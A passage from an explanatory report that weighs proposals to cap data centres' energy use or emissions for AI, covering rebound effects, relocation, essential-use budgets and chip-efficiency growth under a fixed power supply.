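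Supporters of sufficiency want to limit data centres' total energy use, mainly because companies reinvest savings in growth. More than 100 organisations signed Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, which calls for moratoria or caps on data centres' energy demand and would give schools, hospitals and households priority when power is short. ECOS's *From innovation to overshoot* (2025) recommends that the EU set legally binding targets for data centres' energy use as well as their emissions. Gujral and colleagues point to companies adding AI to search, office software and other products despite uneven evidence that users want it.

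The argument that companies will reinvest efficiency savings in more computing is strong against relying on efficiency alone, but much weaker against a firm cap on emissions. Under a cap, a company that expands its computing still has to find allowances for the extra pollution, so total emissions can't rise however much AI people use. An emissions cap doesn't limit water use, mining or electronic waste, which is a better reason for separate limits on materials. No government has yet tried such limits for AI, so there is no evidence of what they would do.

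Critics of caps say that computing will move elsewhere and people will lose useful services. Johor gives the first objection some support, but the second is harder to assess because nobody has measured what Singapore or Ireland lost. Unless it made an exception, an energy cap would also restrict a data centre running on new wind power as much as one running on coal. Warwick Business School suggests limiting "compute budgets" mainly for non-essential or entertainment uses, which would reduce the loss but require someone to decide which uses are essential.

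AI could keep growing under a cap on electricity. If chips keep getting 30 to 40% more energy-efficient each year, a data centre with a fixed supply of power could do roughly four or five times as much computing after five years by replacing its hardware. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 while their chips also improved, so their computing probably about doubled that year. A cap would slow that growth to about a third a year, and the loss would be whatever the missing computing would have been worth.
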